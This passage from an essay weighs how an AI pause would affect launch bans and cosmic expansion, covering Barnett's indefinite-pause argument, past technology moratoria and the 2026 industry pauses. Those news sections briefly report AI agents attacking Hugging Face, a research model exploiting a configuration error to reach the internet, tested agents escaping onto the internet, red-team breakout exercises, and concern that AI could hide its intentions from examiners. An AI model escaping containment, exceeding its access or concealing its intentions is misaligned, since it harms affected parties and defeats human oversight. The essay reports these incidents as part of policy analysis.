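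He concedes that an early launch might not be the point of no return. A craft launched in the next few decades would be slow, so a later mission could overtake it and offer its passengers a place in the common system. A craft that left for Proxima in 2050 at a twentieth of light speed would arrive in 2135. A second craft travelling at a fifth of light speed could leave as late as 2113 and still arrive first, so a ten-year AI pause would leave plenty of time to catch the slow one. If the slow craft could build more craft, though, cosmic expansion would have started in 2050.

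Forethought's proposal to put a superintelligent nightwatchman on every probe makes a related exception for very slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves, which the researchers say would pose no threat. If governments adopted this exception, a slow self-replicating probe could leave legally, and expansion could start while the agreement held. The nightwatchmen would have to be ready before the first probe that could win a space race or destroy the universe, and nobody knows how capable such a probe would need to be.

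Forethought's broader list of options includes non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon that countries sign with the United States. These would be easier to negotiate than a treaty, but they offer little protection against a single launch. MacAskill notes in a Forethought essay that the temporary terms of the early Intelsat agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A short ban might therefore attract more members, but every renewal would give them a chance to leave.

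### How an AI pause would affect a launch ban

A pause would give governments more time to write the rules. The Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, ten years after the first satellite was launched. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and it lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the resulting challenges. At their usual speed, governments might not agree on a ban until after the first craft had left. Delaying AI by ten years would help if they used those years to negotiate.

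The extra time would also lengthen the period when nobody knows who will lead, which is when rivals have the most reason to agree to share. But rivals might use that time to improve their bargaining positions. 80,000 Hours worries that competition to land people on Mars or build on the Moon could establish uncooperative habits that make later agreements much harder. A pause in AI would not stop either project.

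Enforcement might need advanced AI, depending on what governments want to enforce. People could use satellites and inspectors to look for large launchers, much as they monitor nuclear tests now. Watching for craft that weigh a few hundred grams would be far harder, and AI might have to do much of it. The nightwatchmen would need superintelligence because they would have to control a whole star system without help from Earth. Forethought's researchers would probably oppose their own proposal unless someone could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

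A pause just short of superintelligence could therefore be dangerous. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, expert-level AI keeps working for years before superintelligence arrives. If those systems could design a replicator, people could build a starship before anyone could build a nightwatchman, and humans would have to enforce the launch ban in the meantime. Halting AI at today's level would avoid this by delaying the replicator too, but it would also delay the start of expansion.

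A world that could pause AI might also be better able to restrain launches. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a halt would require global coordination to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, from the same institute, would set up such a system. Governments that had agreed on inspections, thresholds and penalties for AI could use some of the same methods for launchers and self-copying machines.

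An AI pause would in some ways be harder to keep than a launch ban. A company that broke the pause might profit within months, whereas a starship would return nothing for decades. But inspectors who discovered a secret training run could shut it down, while nobody could recall a craft travelling at a tenth of light speed. A launch ban would also have to last longer. Deudney's "several centuries" would suggest a wait of at least three hundred years. An agreement with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 5 per cent chance of lasting three hundred.

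This link affects the expected delay from a pause. The earlier average of eight years for a ten-year pause assumed a one-in-five chance of a lasting fixed-date ban. If countries able to keep a ten-year pause had an even chance of keeping such a ban, the average delay would be five years. This would be true even if the pause did not cause the ban, as long as the same governments were capable of both. A pause by one country or a few companies would be much weaker evidence of whether rivals could restrain one another.

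### What would settle the dispute

The weight of the first working replicator would be the most useful thing to learn, because it determines how many groups could launch and whether others would notice. If early replicators weigh hundreds of tonnes, a few governments could watch one another, and a ban might last for decades. If engineers get the weight close to Armstrong and Sandberg's 30 grams, Olson's objection becomes very hard to answer.

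Mining on the Moon would test whether countries follow rules in space when breaking them is profitable. If countries still obeyed the Outer Space Treaty's ban on territorial claims once a mine there was profitable, that would be stronger evidence than their compliance over the past sixty years, when there was nothing to mine at a profit. An international AI pause would be another test, especially if inspectors published how many violations they found and how long each had gone unnoticed.

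## Whether a pause on AI would stay temporary

The examples so far assume that an AI pause ends on schedule and delays advanced AI by a known number of years, but a real pause might do neither. Governments might keep extending it, so that advanced AI and the first launch came much later than planned. Or developers might collect chips and better methods during the pause and then make up much of the lost time. A pause that prevented a disaster could even make the first launch happen earlier than it would have without the pause.

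### How a short pause could become a long one

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) put the chance of an open-ended pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He defined this as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, though they need not last for ever. Three years later, he argued for faster AI development.

He describes three ways this could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI outright because they feared it, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a ban they had meant to be short. Or, without any ban, regulators might keep adding requirements until nobody could afford to comply.

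Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default, partly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many researchers worry that an AI could hide its intentions even from people examining it closely. Barnett doubts that companies could supply proof of safety within decades if the law demanded it. He also expects a sudden jump in ability when a pause ends, because developers would have more computing power by then. Officials who foresaw this jump might extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger.

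Even a modest chance of a long extension can greatly increase the average delay. Suppose a pause meant to last two years has a 70 per cent chance of ending on time and a 30 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. On average it lasts 10.4 years, more than five times as long as planned.

A long pause would be hard to maintain. Barnett compares it to closing tax havens, which survive because countries get richer by refusing to cooperate, and he thinks the reward for breaking an AI ban would be far larger. Breaking the ban would also get cheaper over time. By one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, developers might eventually train human-level AI with 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million when he wrote. If governments made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. Researchers can also improve methods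 in small experiments and share them in papers, so stopping this progress would mean policing what researchers tell each other.

He tentatively concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government and perhaps a global police state. He also fears that such a regime would damage society long after the pause ended, much as decades of communist rule still affect how East Germans vote.

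One reader replied that countries would almost certainly give up the pause rather than accept a police state. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies. If the reader is right, countries would drop a pause once it became hard to enforce, so the pause would delay expansion by a few decades at most. Centuries of delay would require governments to build the police state Barnett fears and maintain it.

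### Pauses on other technologies

Past pauses have turned out very differently from one another.

| What stopped | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon tests, 1958 | One year at first | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Some genetic engineering experiments, 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the risks | Most could resume after February 1975 |
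| American funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Until the government had reviewed it | Funding could resume from December 2017 |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | Became part of a nuclear phase-out; the last reactors closed in 2023 |
| New American nuclear reactors, 1978 | Nobody announced a pause | No company started building another until 2013 |

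Barnett counts the 1958 test moratorium among the pauses that hardened into law. But it broke down two years before the treaty.

The best-known temporary pause was on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead in laboratories with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. By 1978, scientists at the new company Genentech had produced human insulin in bacteria, so any delay to the field was probably short.

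That pause was easy to end because the biologists had named the experiments they were worried about and planned a meeting to decide what to do. Sealed laboratories and weakened microbes let them go ahead without first proving that every experiment was harmless. AI developers have no equally trusted form of containment, since some of the agents they were testing in 2026 got out onto the internet.

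The American nuclear industry stalled without any decision to stop. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Then growth in demand slowed, costs rose and regulators kept adding requirements, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nuclear power has supplied only about a fifth of American electricity since the late 1980s.

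Economics as well as regulation caused the stall in nuclear power. Power companies could also burn coal or gas instead, which made it easier to give up on reactors. Advanced AI has no such substitute, so companies and governments would push much harder to restart it. The nuclear case still shows that a technology can stall for 35 years without a ban, and with no set date for anyone to reconsider.

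### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused parts of their own work several times in 2026, usually for days or weeks. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its newest models for release, after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

At the end of August, Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it had paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the changes but told Fortune that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns rather than ad hoc decisions.

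OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on October 1.

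The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. The day before, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had described other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

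Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a slowdown but not a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He argues that developers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable and they spent that time on safety. He does not claim that any particular measure would gain that much time.

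In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He proposed laws that would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. This is the kind of power Barnett worries about, because the agency could slow development a little more each year without announcing a ban.

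Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its security by then. As of early December the pause was still under way. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

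Outsiders cannot easily check a delay like Anthropic's. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, and it released two new models on November 9. The commentator still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

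These companies lose money while they wait, so they have a financial reason to restart. Their short pauses are therefore weak evidence of what governments would do, since officials might be blamed for an accident after a restart but rarely for waiting. A law that required a pause would be much better evidence, especially if lawmakers set an end date or a test for restarting and then kept to it.

Such a law doesn't exist yet. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The article is an interview with two of the more than two dozen researchers who, in October 2026, proposed a stop of about ten years. During that time, chipmakers would produce only chips that can run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones.

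### Catching up afterwards

Chips and methods keep improving during a halt to large training runs, so developers could make up some of the lost progress in one jump when the halt ended. People in the field call this built-up capacity an overhang.

The delay then depends on how much of the usual progress continues. If a share *s* continues and developers can use it as soon as the pause ends, a pause of *L* years delays advanced AI by

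*L* × (1 − *s*)

Figures in Barnett's essay give a rough sense of *s*. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. In computer vision, by one estimate, better methods halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued, a fixed budget could buy about 3.3 times as much effective computing each year. Suppose that effective computing normally grows tenfold a year because budgets rise too. After a two-year pause with budgets held fixed, developers would have about 11 times the original effective computing instead of 100 times, putting them about one year behind.

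*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, by Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates how much Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous AI abilities. The group's model suggests they would arrive only two or three days later, about 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the pause, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the effect on the first launch would still be a couple of days at most.

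Under Amodei's proposal, developers would instead have to wait after each improvement. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer than the wait itself because developers would have to wait more than once. The estimate is highly uncertain. It assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has started a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout, Lifland expects the automation of AI research to be delayed by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four.

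These estimates come from a model, not from observed pauses, but they suggest that whether a pause stops AI from doing AI research matters more than how long it postpones one training run. A pause that lets that research continue mostly builds up an overhang.

Catch-up might also be weaker than the overhang argument assumes. Many improvements come from experiments on large models, which a pause would rule out. Investors might stop paying for chips that companies couldn't use, and researchers might move to other fields. The longer the pause, the more of the industry would have to start again. American nuclear companies did not catch up after their 35-year gap. Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the first reactor they started and finished after the gap, took about ten years to build and went far over budget.

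The effects of a pause also depend on its rules. Charlie_Guthmann imagines a pause in which each team could still update a model, using perhaps 1% of its original training compute each year. That would preserve skills and let some progress continue. The ten-year chip proposal would leave almost no hardware overhang, because there would be few new training chips when it ended. Factories would first have to switch back to making them, so advanced AI might arrive more than ten years late.

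An overhang therefore shortens the delay if the pause ends, but it also gives officials a reason not to end it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, so nobody can control it.

### A world without advanced AI

Some people think a very long pause could lead to stagnation or collapse, not just delay expansion. In his blog post *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander thought that without AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century. Engineered pandemics worried him most, followed by economic stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates. He also put the risk of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, and thought short, carefully designed pauses could help.

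Even without a collapse, people might live much as they do now for another 100,000 years, never build a starship, and eventually be killed by a supervolcano or an asteroid. Almost everything humanity could have done in the universe would be lost, so for someone who cares about the total value of the future, this would be nearly as bad as extinction today.

The usual reply is that other industries would carry on, as they did while American nuclear power stagnated. Governments and public opinion have also held back human cloning, gene editing of embryos and research on artificially cooling the climate, without a police state.

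The same history suggests that a ban in one leading country can hold back an industry almost everywhere. Researchers and suppliers cluster in a few places and often don't move when the rules tighten, and most other countries find it easier to copy a technology than to invent it. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows the design of one that American engineers ran in the 1960s. If AI is similar, a long pause would need less enforcement than Barnett expects. That would make a lasting pause more likely, but also less harmful to everything else.

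AI may be harder to contain, since people can do the research remotely and copy the finished software in minutes. The precedents have also lasted only about fifty years, so they provide little evidence about a thousand-year ban, which each generation would have to persuade the next to keep.

Even a permanent ban on advanced AI would not necessarily prevent cosmic expansion if progress in other fields continued. In the earlier invented example, people without advanced AI launch in 2600 instead of 2065. That 535-year delay would put about one in ten million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Far more would be lost if people never launched, either because they couldn't build a self-copying machine without advanced AI or because their civilisation collapsed first.

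If a ten-year pause has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in permanent stagnation, the expected loss from that risk is 0.1 per cent of everything humanity could reach. Launching nine years late loses 1.8 parts in a billion. The expected loss from stagnation is therefore more than 500,000 times the loss from the delay, and equal to the loss from a certain delay of about five million years.

If a pause had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to stagnation but also cut the risk of a permanent catastrophe from AI by 0.1 percentage points, the two effects would cancel. Someone who thinks the pause would cut that risk by a full percentage point should accept it despite the chance of stagnation.

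Barnett doesn't consider permanent stagnation particularly plausible, and arithmetic supports him. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given year would have about a one-in-23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. A stable world government could make that annual chance much smaller, so his argument about enforcement matters. He also questions whether a very long delay would do little harm. Our descendants' values might drift so far in a million years that what they built in space would be worth less to us.

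A temporary pause can also raise the risk. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause would leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers, including those from existing AI, that more advanced AI might have reduced. If these dangers carried a 1 per cent risk of permanent disaster per century, a ten-year pause would add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk. This is the same amount as in the worked example, but the calculation assumes that advanced AI would remove these dangers and add none of its own.

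### Setbacks that a pause might prevent

A pause could make the first launch happen sooner if it prevented a disaster from which civilisation would recover slowly. An AI-assisted pandemic or war might destroy industry without killing everyone, and the survivors might need centuries to rebuild it.

Suppose such a disaster would delay the launch by 200 years, and a ten-year pause would delay it by nine. The pause brings the launch forward on average if it cuts the chance of the disaster by more than 4.5 percentage points. If it cut the chance from 10 to 4 per cent, it would avoid twelve years of delay on average and add nine, so the launch would come about three years sooner.

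Preventing smaller disasters would not save enough time to make up for a pause that long. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That damage would be less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year, so rebuilding would delay a starship by months at most.

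The political reaction to an accident could delay AI for longer than the accident itself. If an AI disaster led to a stall as long as the American nuclear one, advanced AI could arrive 35 years late. A two-year pause that cut the chance of such a stall by ten percentage points would prevent three and a half years of delay on average, which is longer than the pause itself. The pause would reduce that chance only if developers used the time to make accidents less likely.

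A badly planned pause could raise the chance of the disaster it was meant to prevent, which would delay the start of cosmic expansion even further. Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If a pause came too early and seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse another when they needed one. An overhang could also make the jump after the pause more dangerous than steady progress would have been.
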